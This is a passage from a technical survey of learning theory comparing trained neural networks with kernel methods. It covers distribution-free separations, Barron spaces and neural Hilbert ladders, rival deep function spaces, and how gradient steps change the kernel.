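Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, compare a small trained network with all kernel methods at once. The network is residual, which means that a layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it:

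$$f(x) = A\big(z + \phi(Uz + b_2)\big), \qquad z = \phi(Wx + b_1).$$

The targets have a matching form, $F(x) + \alpha\,G(F(x))$, where $F$ and $G$ are smooth functions with complexities $C_F$ and $C_G$, and $\alpha$ is small. For any input distribution, SGD on both hidden layers reaches a squared error of $\delta$ from about $C_F^2/\delta^2$ examples, as long as $\delta$ is at least about $(\alpha C_G)^4$. On some simple distributions, no kernel method, including the conjugate kernel, can get below $\sqrt\delta$ with the same number of examples.

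If $\alpha = 0.1$ and $C_G$ is about 1, the network can reach an error of about 0.0001, while the kernel stops at about 0.01, the error that remains after learning $F$ and ignoring the composite term. The network learns $F$ in its lower layer and then only has to fit $G$ as a function of $F$, whereas a kernel has to learn $G(F(x))$ directly from $x$. If $F$ consists of two linear functions of a $d$-dimensional Gaussian input and $G$ is a polynomial of degree ten, the network needs on the order of $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, while earlier guarantees for learning the same targets needed on the order of $d^{10}$.

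The network's guarantee in this paper holds for every input distribution, although Barzilai counts the paper among those that assume a particular one. Only the kernels' failure is shown for a chosen distribution. The kernel also learns $F$, which is most of the target, so the gap between the network and the kernel appears only when the required error is small.

### Learning on every input distribution

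Daniely and Malach's network succeeds because the inputs expose the relevant bits, and most other separations also rely on favourable inputs. In *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?* (2026), an open problem posed at the Conference on Learning Theory, Feldman, Kamath and Srebro asked whether this reliance is unavoidable. If a network can learn a class of functions on every input distribution, must some small set of fixed features also work for the whole class?

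They measure the fixed features by the dimension complexity of the class. This is the smallest $p$ for which some features $\Phi_1, \dots, \Phi_p$ allow every function $h$ in the class to take the form

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{p} w_k \Phi_k(x)\Big) \quad \text{for all inputs } x,$$

with weights $w_k$ that may depend on $h$. A class of low dimension complexity is easy to learn if the features are easy to compute, because efficient algorithms exist for linear classifiers. Feldman and colleagues asked about the converse. Their question has one version for SGD on neural networks and another for statistical query algorithms. For statistical queries, the conjecture is that the dimension complexity is at most a constant times $q/\tau^2$ for any algorithm that makes $q$ queries, each for an average with error tolerance $\tau$.

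Patel refuted the statistical-query version in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (September 2026). Each input has $m^3$ bits in $m$ blocks of $m^2$ bits. With $m = 10$, that is 1,000 bits in ten blocks of 100. Each function in the class has one conjunction per block and is true if at least one conjunction holds.

The lower bound on the features comes from an older theorem by Razborov and Sherstov. The values of all the functions on all the inputs form a table of signs. If $p$ features could represent the class, some matrix of rank at most $p$ would have the same signs as the table. Razborov and Sherstov proved that any matrix matching the signs in a certain part of this table has rank at least $2^{\Omega(m)}$, where $\Omega(m)$ means at least a constant times $m$.

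The learning algorithm starts from a weak rule. If $m = 10$ and the function is true on about half of the inputs, one of its ten conjunctions must hold on at least one input in 30. A rule that answers "true" exactly when this conjunction holds is right on every input where the function is false and on some where it is true, so its accuracy is at least 52%. For general $m$, its accuracy is at least $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{5m}$.

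The algorithm isn't given the conjunction, but Diakonikolas and colleagues had recently found a faster way to search a block for a rule nearly as accurate as the best conjunction. Their method takes $2^{\tilde O(m^{2/3})}$ queries, where $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors. Boosting, a standard method for combining many rules that are each slightly better than chance, then reduces the error to 1%.

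Learning the class therefore takes about $2^{m^{2/3}}$ queries with a tolerance of about $2^{-m^{2/3}}$, but the class needs about $2^m$ fixed features. To make the class learnable in polynomial time, Patel applies the construction to only about $(\log n)^{9/2}$ of $n$ bits. The dimension complexity is then roughly $n^{\sqrt{\log n}}$, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

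*VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic AI system that proposes theorems in learning theory, tries to prove them and changes the assumptions when a proof fails. The system also worked on both versions of the problem, but it produced upper bounds on the dimension complexity only under extra conditions. One of its theorems covers two-layer ReLU networks without biases and targets with $h(-x) = -h(x)$. Since $\max(z,0) - \max(-z,0) = z$, the part of such a network's output that changes sign with the input is linear. If SGD learns the class on every distribution to an error below $1/(2n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of input bits, then every function in the class is a linear classifier on the raw input. Another theorem assumes that no neuron switches on or off during training, which nearly freezes the features.

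For statistical queries, VALG's bound requires the algorithm's average outputs to span a space of polynomial dimension. Zhang and colleagues identified removing this condition as the remaining problem, but Patel's class shows that the condition cannot be removed completely.

### A network that learns the same class

Barzilai proved in October 2026 that a two-layer neural network can learn Patel's class on every input distribution. Each hidden neuron receives the literals of one block, which are its bits and their negations. Training takes one gradient step on the hidden layer and then runs SGD on the readout alone.

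The hidden step uses only the sign of each derivative, and it adds random noise to every neuron's bias, drawn afresh for each example in the batch. For a few neurons, the noise happens to switch the neuron on for a small set $U$ of examples labelled "true" and off for all the others. Only the examples in $U$ then affect the neuron's gradient. The step raises its weight by 1 on every literal that is true in at least one of them and leaves its other weights unchanged. Apart from a small random term, the sum that the neuron receives becomes

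$$\text{constant} - \big(\text{number of literals true in } x \text{ but false throughout } U\big).$$

Suppose a block has four bits, the conjunction is "$x_1$ and not $x_2$", and $U$ contains the inputs 1001 and 1010. The only literals false in both inputs are "not $x_1$" and "$x_2$", and the conjunction is violated exactly when at least one of them is true. The neuron now counts violated conditions, and the conjunction holds when the count is zero.

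With larger blocks, a small set $U$ usually leaves some irrelevant literals in the count. The proof therefore combines many counters into a function that ignores inputs whose count exceeds a cutoff $r$ and uses a polynomial to detect which of the rest have zero violations. A higher cutoff allows a smaller set $U$, of about $m^2/r$ examples, which more neurons will match by chance, but it requires a polynomial of higher degree, about $\sqrt r$. The width grows exponentially with both the size of $U$ and the degree, and these balance at $r = m^{4/3}$, where each is about $m^{2/3}$.

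The network trains to error $\epsilon$ in total time at most $\exp(O(m^{2/3}\log^2(m/\epsilon)))$, while a model with fixed features needs at least $2^{\Omega(m)}$ of them. For a time budget $R$, this gives a class that the network learns within the budget but that requires $R^{\Omega((\log R)^{1/3})}$ fixed features.

The theorem is about growth rates, not networks of practical size. If all the hidden constants were 1, the time bound would fall below the feature bound only for $m$ above about 100 million. The architecture also builds in information about the target class, because each neuron receives exactly one of the target's blocks. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary SGD, without the added noise, can achieve a similar separation. Zhang and colleagues state the question formally for ordinary SGD on a fully connected network, and that version remains open.

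### Exact and approximate features

Karchmer and Malach proved a theorem in 2025 that seems to suggest the opposite. It applies when mini-batch SGD learns every function in a class on every input distribution. In that case, for any probability distribution over the functions in the class, there is a way to draw random features so that a linear readout approximates at least 99% of the functions well. The number of features is polynomial in the number of training steps, the number of parameters and the inverse of the precision of the gradients. The theorem assumes rounded gradients and batches large enough to average out most of the sampling noise, which rules out networks that simulate arbitrary algorithms.

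The proof translates SGD into statistical queries. It then shows that if statistical queries can learn the class, a single random feature has a fair chance of predicting a typical target slightly better than guessing. Boosting combines many such features into an accurate predictor.

The results are compatible because they concern different requirements on the features. Dimension complexity requires one set of features to represent every function in the class without error. Karchmer and Malach allow small errors, let the features fail on a few functions, and let the choice of features depend on how likely each function is. Since their proof uses statistical queries, it should also apply to Patel's class. About $2^{m^{2/3}}$ random features, drawn from a suitable distribution, should then approximate most functions in that class, even though representing all of them without error takes about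 $2^m$.

Kamath and colleagues had already found a class of functions for which the difference between exact and approximate representation is exponential. Each function is a list of if-then rules whose conditions are conjunctions over separate groups of bits. With $n$ input bits, exact representation requires at least $2^{\Omega(n^{1/4})}$ features. But on the order of $n^4/\epsilon$ random features are enough to approximate every function in the class with an average error of $\epsilon$ on any input distribution. The construction uses extremely large features and weights, so the usual guarantees based on the kernel norm do not apply to it.

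A high dimension complexity is therefore weak evidence that random features will do badly in practice. Knowing that suitable random features exist is also weak evidence that they will do well, because Karchmer and Malach's theorem gives no reason to think an ordinary network's initial weights would supply them. Karchmer and Malach conclude that gradient descent needs helpful input distributions to go far beyond random features on typical targets. Parities are consistent with this conclusion, since gradient descent finds the relevant bits when the inputs are biased but gets almost no signal when they are uniform.

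## The function space of trained networks

Lower bounds show where fixed features fail. To describe what a network can represent when training can choose the hidden weights, theorists look for a larger function space, with a complexity measure that plays the role of the kernel norm. They have largely settled the question for networks with two layers of weights, but deeper networks have several rival proposals, most of which generalise the two-layer answer.

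### One kernel space or all of them

Take one hidden layer of ReLUs, $\sigma(t) = \max(t, 0)$, whose weight vectors $u$ have length 1 and follow a probability distribution $\pi$. At infinite width its kernel is

$$\kappa_\pi(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi}\big[\sigma(u \cdot x)\,\sigma(u \cdot y)\big],$$

and its kernel space consists of the functions

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi}\big[a(u)\,\sigma(u \cdot x)\big] \quad \text{with } \mathbb{E}[a(u)^2] < \infty.$$

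Here $a$ is the readout, and the kernel norm of $f$ is the smallest root mean square of any $a$ that produces $f$. If $\pi$ is uniform over all directions, $\kappa_\pi$ is the conjugate kernel of a random ReLU layer, up to a constant factor. For this $\pi$ and $d$ input coordinates, norms under $\kappa_\pi$ are $\sqrt{2d}$ times those under the normalised kernel.

Training the hidden layer changes $\pi$. The Barron space contains every function that some choice of $\pi$ represents at finite cost, and the Barron norm is the lowest such cost:

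$$\|f\|_{\mathcal B} = \inf_{\pi,\,a}\ \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi}|a(u)|.$$

E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models*, proved that this space is exactly the union of the kernel spaces of all the $\kappa_\pi$. (They measure a weight vector by the sum of its absolute entries instead of its length, which changes the norm but not the space.)

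One half of the proof is immediate. The average of $|a|$ never exceeds its root mean square, so every one of these kernel spaces lies inside the Barron space. For the other half, suppose that $f$ has a readout $a$ with $\mathbb{E}|a(u)| = A$. Define a new distribution $\pi'$ that reweights $\pi$ in proportion to $|a(u)|$. Then

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi'}\big[\pm A\,\sigma(u \cdot x)\big],$$

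where the sign is that of $a(u)$. Every coefficient now has size $A$, so $f$ has norm at most $A$ in the kernel space of $\pi'$. The function $3\sigma(u_1 \cdot x) - \sigma(u_2 \cdot x)$, for example, has norm at most 4. Put probability 3/4 on $u_1$ and 1/4 on $u_2$, with coefficients 4 and $-4$.

The Barron norm of a function is its smallest kernel norm over all distributions of hidden weights. The conjugate kernel uses the same distribution for every target, while the Barron norm uses the best distribution for each target.

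On inputs from the unit cube, E and colleagues show that some network with $m$ hidden neurons approximates $f$ with a mean squared error of at most $3\|f\|_{\mathcal B}^2/m$. If the norm is 10, a network with 30,000 neurons can reach a root-mean-square error of 0.1, regardless of the number of inputs. They also prove the converse result that if two-layer networks with bounded path norm converge to a continuous function, that function lies in the Barron space.

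The wave $\cos(\omega \cdot x)$ shows how much the choice of distribution matters. The Fourier criterion bounds its Barron norm by $2\|\omega\|_1^2 + 2$, where $\|\omega\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $\omega$, so doubling a high frequency multiplies the bound by about 4 in any dimension. In the conjugate kernel space, the norm depends on derivatives up to order $d/2 + 1$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, so with ten inputs doubling the frequency multiplies the norm by about 64.

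The larger space is harder to compute with. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (2014) points out that random sampling or kernel regression is enough to learn in a fixed kernel space, while learning in the larger space requires dedicated optimisation algorithms that may take more than polynomially many steps. The paper nevertheless calls the fixed kernel space "too small" to adapt to the target.

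### A single neuron has infinite kernel norm

The simplest function missing from the conjugate kernel space is a single neuron $\sigma(u \cdot x)$. To prove this for inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere, let $Y_{k,1}, \dots, Y_{k,N_k}$ be orthonormal spherical harmonics of degree $k$, where $N_k$ is the number of independent harmonics of that degree. Since $\sigma(u \cdot x)$ depends only on the angle between $u$ and $x$, it has an expansion with a single coefficient $\lambda_k$ for each degree:

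$$\sigma(u \cdot x) = \sum_k \lambda_k \sum_{j=1}^{N_k} Y_{k,j}(u)\, Y_{k,j}(x).$$

Multiply this by the same expansion for $y$ and average over uniformly random $u$. Orthonormality removes all the mixed terms and leaves

$$\kappa(x,y) = \sum_k \lambda_k^2 \sum_{j=1}^{N_k} Y_{k,j}(x)\, Y_{k,j}(y),$$

so the kernel's eigenvalue for degree $k$ is $\mu_k = \lambda_k^2$.

Now fix $u$ and consider the neuron as a function of $x$. The mean square of its degree-$k$ part is $\lambda_k^2 \sum_j Y_{k,j}(u)^2$. A standard identity, which *The $L^\infty$ Learnability of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2023) also uses, gives

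$$\sum_{j=1}^{N_k} Y_{k,j}(u)\,Y_{k,j}(v) = N_k\, P_k(u \cdot v),$$

where $P_k$ is a Legendre polynomial with $P_k(1) = 1$. Setting $v = u$ shows that the mean square is $\lambda_k^2 N_k$. The squared kernel norm divides each mean square by its eigenvalue, so

$$\|\sigma(u \cdot x)\|^2 = \sum_{k:\,\lambda_k \neq 0} \frac{\lambda_k^2 N_k}{\lambda_k^2} = \sum_{k:\,\lambda_k \neq 0} N_k.$$

The ReLU, like every activation that is not a polynomial, contains infinitely many degrees, so this sum is infinite. But a power $(u \cdot x)^p$ contains no degree above $p$, so *On the Approximation Properties of Random ReLU Features* (2018) gets a finite norm for it from a similar sum.

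The neuron's Barron norm is 1, because $\pi$ can put all its probability on $u$. Under the uniform distribution, a small patch of directions around $u$ has a small probability $p$. A readout that uses only this patch needs coefficients of about $1/p$, so its mean square is also about $1/p$, which grows without limit as the patch shrinks.

Kernel functions can still approximate the neuron. With 100 inputs, keeping only the neuron's harmonics up to degree two gives a function of norm 72 that captures 97.8% of the neuron's mean square. Including harmonics up to degree four raises the norm to 2,100 and the share to 99.1%, and including those up to degree six raises them to 40,000 and 99.5%.

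The Barron norm grows only in proportion to the weights, so even the steep neuron that Yehudai and Shamir use to prove their exponential lower bound on random features has a Barron norm of at most order $d^4$.

### Neural Hilbert ladders

Chen (2023), in *Neural Hilbert Ladders*, extends the Barron space to $L$ layers of weights by repeating the choice of distribution at every layer. The construction starts with the space $\mathcal{H}^{(1)}$ of linear functions $z \cdot x$, whose norm is the length of $z$. For each level $l$ from 1 to $L-1$, choose a probability distribution $\mu^{(l)}$ over functions in $\mathcal{H}^{(l)}$. A function $h$ drawn from it stands for the sum that one neuron receives before its activation. These neurons define a kernel

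$$\kappa^{(l)}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu^{(l)}}\big[\sigma(h(x))\,\sigma(h(y))\big],$$

and the kernel space of $\kappa^{(l)}$ is the next level, $\mathcal{H}^{(l+1)}$. The whole chain is a neural Hilbert ladder, and it represents the functions in its top level $\mathcal{H}^{(L)}$.

For the ReLU, the complexity of a function is its lowest cost over all ladders that represent it:

$$\mathcal{C}^{(L)}(f) = \inf\ \|f\|_{\mathcal{H}^{(L)}} \prod_{l=1}^{L-1} \Big(\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu^{(l)}} \|h\|_{\mathcal{H}^{(l)}}^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

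The product does not depend on how a ladder divides the scale of its weights between the layers. Doubling all the functions at one level multiplies the next kernel by 4 and halves every norm in its space, so the doubling and halving cancel in the product. With $L = 2$, the only choice is the distribution of the first layer's weights, and the complexity equals the Barron norm.

A finite network is a ladder in which, at each level, $\mu^{(l)}$ gives equal probability to each neuron of the corresponding hidden layer. Chen bounds the complexity of the network's function by a product of layer-wise weight norms. In the ordinary scaling and without biases, this is the product of the Frobenius norms of the weight matrices (the square root of the sum of each matrix's squared entries). A network of any finite width therefore has finite complexity.

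In the other direction, a ReLU network of width $m$ can approximate any function of finite complexity. For inputs of length at most 1, the mean squared error is at most

$$\frac{(L-1)^2\, \mathcal{C}^{(L)}(f)^2}{m}.$$

The proof draws $m$ functions at random from each $\mu^{(l)}$ and connects them into a network, and the error adds up from layer to layer. With three layers of weights and a complexity of 10, reaching a typical error of 0.1 requires 40,000 neurons per hidden layer.

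The generalisation theorem bounds the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random labels of $\pm1$ on $n$ examples. For ReLU networks and functions of complexity at most $M$, the bound is

$$\frac{M\,(\sqrt{2L \ln 2} + 1)}{\sqrt n}.$$

If $M = 10$, this falls below 0.1 at about 92,000 examples for three layers and 223,000 for ten. The number of examples needed grows only linearly with depth, although the class combines infinitely many kernel spaces.

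Letting the distribution vary can make some guarantees worse. A function of norm $M$ in the normalised conjugate kernel of one ReLU layer can have a Barron norm of up to $\sqrt{2d}\,M$. With $d = 100$ inputs, that is about 14 times as large, and the guarantee then requires about 200 times as many examples. The fixed kernel can have the better guarantee for functions that use all directions about equally, while the ladder has the better one for functions built from a few neurons.

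### A function that needs three layers

For $d \ge 2$ inputs, the pyramid $f(x) = \max(0,\ 1 - |x_1| - \dots - |x_d|)$ has finite complexity with three layers of weights but not with two. Since $|x_i| = \sigma(x_i) + \sigma(-x_i)$, a first hidden layer with $2d$ neurons and a second with one neuron compute it exactly. If the bias counts as one more weighted neuron, the complexity is at most $2d + 1$.

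*Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) cites a theorem that helps show why two layers fail. If a continuous function on the whole input space has finitely many linear pieces and finite two-layer cost, then a finite two-layer network computes it exactly. Each neuron in such a network bends along an entire hyperplane, which extends to infinity, and bends along different hyperplanes cannot cancel except where the hyperplanes cross. The pyramid is zero outside a bounded region and has no bends there, so no finite two-layer network can compute it, and by the theorem its two-layer cost is infinite. With one input, a hyperplane is a single point, so the argument fails, and three neurons can compute the pyramid.

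Chen uses the pyramid to show that the three-level ladder space is strictly larger than the Barron space. Chen's second example, taken from earlier work, is a bump that equals 1 near the origin and falls linearly to 0 at distance 1. Its complexity is at least exponential in the input dimension with two layers, but grows more slowly than the input dimension with three.

### Where the conjugate kernel fits

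Chen describes the conjugate kernel space as one ladder, which the random initialisation fixes. This description is exact for a single hidden layer, where $\mu^{(1)}$ is a distribution over linear functions with random normal weights, and the kernel it defines is the conjugate kernel.

With two or more hidden layers, the description conflicts with the definition. In the wide limit, a random neuron in the second hidden layer receives a draw $h$ from the Gaussian process whose covariance is the first layer's kernel $\kappa^{(1)}$. The definition requires $h$ to lie in the kernel space of $\kappa^{(1)}$. Write $e_i$ for the orthonormal eigenfunctions of this kernel and $\mu_i$ for its nonzero eigenvalues. Then

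$$h = \sum_i \sqrt{\mu_i}\, g_i\, e_i, \qquad \|h\|^2 = \sum_i \frac{\mu_i\, g_i^2}{\mu_i} = \sum_i g_i^2,$$

where the $g_i$ are independent standard normal variables. If there are infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues, this sum is infinite with probability one. The draw almost surely lies outside the kernel space of its own covariance. The problem doesn't arise one level lower, because the linear functions of $d$ inputs have only $d$ eigenvalues and the sum is about $d$.

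A finite random network satisfies the definition, but the norms of its second-layer neurons grow with its width. At width $n$, each of these neurons combines $n$ first-layer neurons with weights of variance $1/n$, and its squared norm in the first layer's kernel space is about $n$. Chen's networks divide these sums by the width instead, which keeps the norms bounded. But under that scaling, random functions above the first hidden layer shrink to zero as the width grows, so the initial ladder in the limit is not the conjugate kernel's either.

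Chen's conclusion still holds for fully connected ReLU networks on the sphere. By Bietti and Bach's equivalence, the conjugate kernel space of a deep network equals that of one random layer with biases, which forms a proper ladder. Chen also proves that adding a layer raises the complexity of a function by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$. Every function in the deep conjugate kernel space therefore has finite complexity at every depth, if the ladders include biases. The deep conjugate kernel space is thus a single kernel space inside the ladder space, although the Gaussian process that generates the kernel isn't a ladder in Chen's sense.

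### Rival function spaces

Before Chen, E and Wojtowytsch had proposed tree-like spaces, which build each level from signed combinations of neurons:

$$f(x) = \int \sigma(g(x))\, d\mu(g).$$

Here $g$ ranges over the functions of norm at most 1 in the level below, and the norm of $f$ is the smallest total weight of any suitable $\mu$. The first level is the Barron space. *Some observations on high-dimensional partial differential equations with Barron data* (2020) notes that the early results covered only the ReLU. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) extended the construction to most common activations in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*.

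For a finite ReLU network, the tree-like cost is at most the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the absolute weights along the path. This cost counts the lower layers separately for each neuron, as if each neuron had its own copy of them. In a ladder, all neurons in a layer share one distribution of neurons in the layer below.

The tree-like cost never exceeds the ladder cost if both use the same norm for the first layer, because the average is at most the root mean square at every level. For example, in a network of 100 separate chains with two hidden neurons each and all weights equal to 1, the sum over paths is 100, while the product of Frobenius norms is $10 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}000$.

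The tree-like space therefore contains every ladder function, but approximating its functions may take much larger networks. By Chen's count, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $L^5/\epsilon^4$ parameters for a ladder function and more than $(L/\epsilon)^L$ for a tree-like one. For $L = 10$ layers and $\epsilon = 0.1$, these are $10^9$ and $10^{20}$, ignoring constants. The number of examples needed differs much less. Nakhleh and Nowak's bound for the ReLU also grows only in proportion to depth, plus a logarithmic term in the number of inputs.

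Tree-like spaces have a true norm, but the ladder complexity is only a quasi-norm, so the complexity of a sum of two functions can exceed the sum of their complexities by up to a constant factor. Heeringa, Spek and Brune (2025), in *Deep Networks are Reproducing Kernel Chains*, consider the ladder complexity's lack of a true norm a defect. They also object that the tree-like spaces have no known kernel structure and may need networks whose width grows exponentially with depth.

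An alternative uses kernels $K(x, w)$ that compare an input with a weight vector instead of with another input. Such a kernel defines a pair of normed spaces, one of functions of $x$ and one of functions of $w$, and neither norm has to come from a dot product. Composing these kernels gives deep networks. Composing the functions of shallow networks instead would insert an extra linear layer between them, which ordinary networks don't have.

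Heeringa and colleagues prove that every deep network belongs to such a chain space. Conversely, on any $N$ data points, every function in the space agrees with a deep network that has at most $N$ neurons per hidden layer. These networks can share the same hidden weights and differ only in the readout, because $N$ suitable features can fit any labels on $N$ points. The theorem limits the size of the network but gives little information about which features a target needs.

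Ongie and Parhi derive the function space implied by weight decay, the penalty on squared weights commonly added to the loss. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can give all its weight matrices the same Frobenius norm without changing its output. The lowest penalty for a given function therefore depends on the product of these norms, which also bounds the ladder complexity. This makes the ladder cost more relevant to practice than its abstract definition suggests. Ongie and Parhi leave open exactly how their space is related to the ladder space. They prove that their cost is not a true norm when there are more than two layers and at least two inputs and two outputs, so a cost that describes real training may not be convex.

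The table shows the width that is enough to fit $N$ examples at the lowest penalised cost, with $L$ layers of weights.

| Space | True norm | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-like | yes | $N^{L-l}$ in hidden layer $l$ |
| Hilbert ladder | no | no theorem |
| Kernel chain | yes | $N$ |
| Weight decay | not in general | $N^2$ |

The most recent proposal, *Variation Brownian Kernel Ladders* (Mohammadigohari, 2026), uses building blocks that each pass one projection $\omega \cdot x$ through a chain of one-dimensional functions $g$ with $g(0) = 0$ and $\int g'(t)^2\,dt \le 1$. The function space consists of weighted sums of these blocks. Deeper spaces are strictly larger under a mild condition, partly because composing such functions can produce rougher ones. Unlike a neuron in the second hidden layer of an ordinary network, however, a block never combines features from different directions.

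### The universality objection

Random features are universal, meaning that with biases and a suitable activation, functions in the conjugate kernel space can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set as closely as one likes. One might therefore object that none of these larger spaces is necessary. The LessWrong post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* argues that very wide networks in the lazy regime cannot learn features because their hidden neurons do not change. A commenter used universality to reply that such networks don't need to learn features, since the ones they start with are good enough for any task.

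The post's author conceded that the features are universal but replied that fitting a function with them may take far too much data. The author added that a method can start with universal features and still learn better ones, so universality cannot explain why lazy networks don't learn features. The commenter accepted that fixed features may be inefficient but considered this a separate issue.

Universality means that the kernel's function space is dense, so it contains functions arbitrarily close to the target. Universality does not bound the norm of those functions. When the target is a single neuron, the norm of the approximations grows without limit as they improve, and so does the number of examples needed for a guarantee.

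Density also does not distinguish between the spaces. The Barron space is dense in the continuous functions too, as *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2018) notes. *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* (2020) describes two ways of completing the set of finite two-layer networks. Allowing all uniform limits gives every continuous function, while bounding the size of the weights gives the Barron space. Polynomials are also dense in the continuous functions, so density alone gives no reason to prefer any of these models to polynomials.

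Another commenter on the post asked whether a large enough random network might already contain something like a car detector. The author replied that it probably would, but at a tiny density, and suggested $2^{-50}$ as a made-up example. If a share $p$ of the random neurons computes a useful feature, a readout that uses only those neurons has kernel norm $1/\sqrt p$, which is about 34 million for $p = 2^{-50}$. Some other combination of neurons might have a smaller norm, but universality gives no reason to expect one. In a Barron space or a ladder, the distribution can concentrate on the useful neurons, so the norm no longer depends on how rare they were at initialisation.

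According to the post, a formal theory of efficiency would have to let the input dimension grow with the number of examples. The writer knew of no such theory, but lower bounds for fixed features on parities and steep neurons now provide part of one. The objection is correct for a fixed input dimension and unlimited data, because a universal kernel eventually learns any continuous target.

These norms are also an incomplete measure of difficulty. *Multi-layer random features and the approximation power of neural networks* (2024) reports that random spherical harmonics have large norms in both the Barron space and the kernel space, yet realistic networks learn them very well with gradient-based training. These theorems guarantee that a moderately sized network can represent a function with a small norm and that a moderate number of examples is enough to identify it, but they give no useful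 guarantee when the norm is large.

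## How training changes the kernel

A small Barron norm or ladder cost shows only that suitable hidden weights exist. Gradient descent can find those weights only if it moves the hidden neurons, and how far the neurons move in a wide network depends mainly on the output scaling.

### When hidden neurons move

Take a two-layer network

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n^{s}} \sum_{j=1}^{n} b_j\, \phi(a_j \cdot x),$$

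in which the readout weights $b_j$ have random signs, and both they and the sums $a_j \cdot x$ start at order one. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes each neuron's sum by order $\eta\, n^{-s}$. As in lazy training, the effects of these $n$ changes on the output add up, to a shift of order

$$n \cdot n^{-s} \cdot \eta\, n^{-s} = \eta\, n^{1-2s}.$$

To change the output by order one, $\eta$ must be of order $n^{2s-1}$, and each neuron's sum then changes by order $n^{s-1}$.

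With $s = 1/2$, the change is of order $1/\sqrt n$, as in the lazy regime, or about 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. With $s = 1$, the mean-field scaling, the change is of order one at any width. The output is then an average of terms with random signs, so it starts close to zero, and each neuron's term has weight only $1/n$. A typical neuron therefore has to change noticeably before the output does.

The difference between $s = 1/2$ and $s = 1$ is even larger for the kernel $\frac1n \sum_j \phi(a_j \cdot x)\,\phi(a_j \cdot y)$. With $s = 1/2$, the neurons' changes have the random signs of the $b_j$ and mostly cancel in this average, so a few steps of training change the kernel by only about $1/n$. At width 1,000 that is about 0.001, whereas the random draw of the initial weights typically moves the kernel about 0.03 away from its infinite-width limit. With $s = 1$, the products of each neuron's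 changes on the two inputs do not cancel, and the kernel changes by order one.

Chen proves that under the mean-field scaling, the kernel of the last hidden layer still converges to a non-random limit at every moment of training. This limit depends on the training data, and its kernel space contains the network's function. The theorem covers smooth activations and training in infinitely small steps.

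The mean-field scaling shrinks random sums to zero above the first hidden layer. As a result, in networks with four or more layers of weights and no random biases, all the neurons in a middle layer end up computing the same function. The maximal-update scaling of Yang and Hu avoids this. Hidden weights start at about $1/\sqrt n$, so that $n$ random terms add up to order one. Training then changes each weight by about $1/n$. These changes line up with the layer's inputs, so together they change the neuron's output by an order-one amount, even though each weight changes by a vanishing fraction of its size.

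In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) compare the scalings in a simulation. The target consisted of two ReLU neurons on 512 input coordinates, and the network had 5,120 hidden neurons. Under a scaling of the mean-field type, which has an extra factor of $1/\sqrt n$ in the output, the neurons' weights moved away from their initial values and aligned with the target's two directions. Without this factor, the weights stayed close to their initial values. Both networks reached a training loss below 0.001.

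### One gradient step

A single step already shows what the neurons move towards. Ba and colleagues study a single-index target $y = h(\beta \cdot x)$ plus noise, where $\beta$ is an unknown unit vector and the $d$ input coordinates are independent standard normal variables. Their network is equivalent to $f(x) = \frac1n \sum_j c_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x)$, with standard normal $c_j$ and initial weights $w_j$ of covariance $I/d$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The output starts near zero, so the first gradient step on $N$ examples moves $w_j$ in proportion to

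$$c_j \cdot \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N y_i\, \sigma'(w_j \cdot x_i)\, x_i \;\approx\; c_j\, \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(Z)]\; g, \qquad g = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The approximation replaces $\sigma'$ by its average, and Ba and colleagues prove that the relative error vanishes as the network and the data grow. All neurons thus move along the same vector $g$, forwards or backwards depending on the sign of $c_j$. The change to the whole weight matrix is close to a matrix of rank one.

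For normally distributed inputs, the expected value of $g$ is $\mathbb{E}[h'(Z)]\,\beta$, so $g$ is a multiple of the target's direction $\beta$ plus sampling noise of length about $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[y^2]\, d/N}$. If the linear part of the target makes up half of the labels' mean square, the cosine of the angle between $g$ and $\beta$ is about 0.58 with one example per input coordinate and 0.91 with ten. For a random direction in 1,000 dimensions, the cosine would be about 0.03.

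The new kernel has a simple form. Let $v$ be $g$ rescaled to unit length, and suppose that the step changes $w_j$ by $s\,c_j v$ for some constant $s$. Because $c_j$ is normal, the new weights are normal too, with covariance

$$\frac1d\, I + s^2\, v v^\top .$$

After the step, the features' kernel is therefore the original conjugate kernel evaluated on inputs stretched along $v$ by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + d s^2}$. With $d = 100$ and $s = 1$, the stretch is about tenfold, which raises the share of the variance of a neuron's sum due to $v$ from 1% to about half on a typical input. Fixed kernels do well when the inputs vary most in the few directions that matter. The gradient step creates this situation even when the inputs vary equally in all directions.

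This can reduce the number of examples needed for learning. On such inputs, a fixed, fully connected kernel needs on the order of a billion examples to learn a cubic in 1,000 coordinates. But if the target has a sizeable linear part, a few thousand examples are enough to locate $\beta$, which leaves only a function of one variable to learn.

### Small steps and large steps

Ba and colleagues measure the benefit of updating the features by fitting a ridge regression on them with fresh examples. They let the number of examples, the width and the input dimension grow in proportion. In this regime, the initial conjugate kernel, the tangent kernel at initialisation and a broad class of other rotation-invariant kernels can learn only the linear part of the target.

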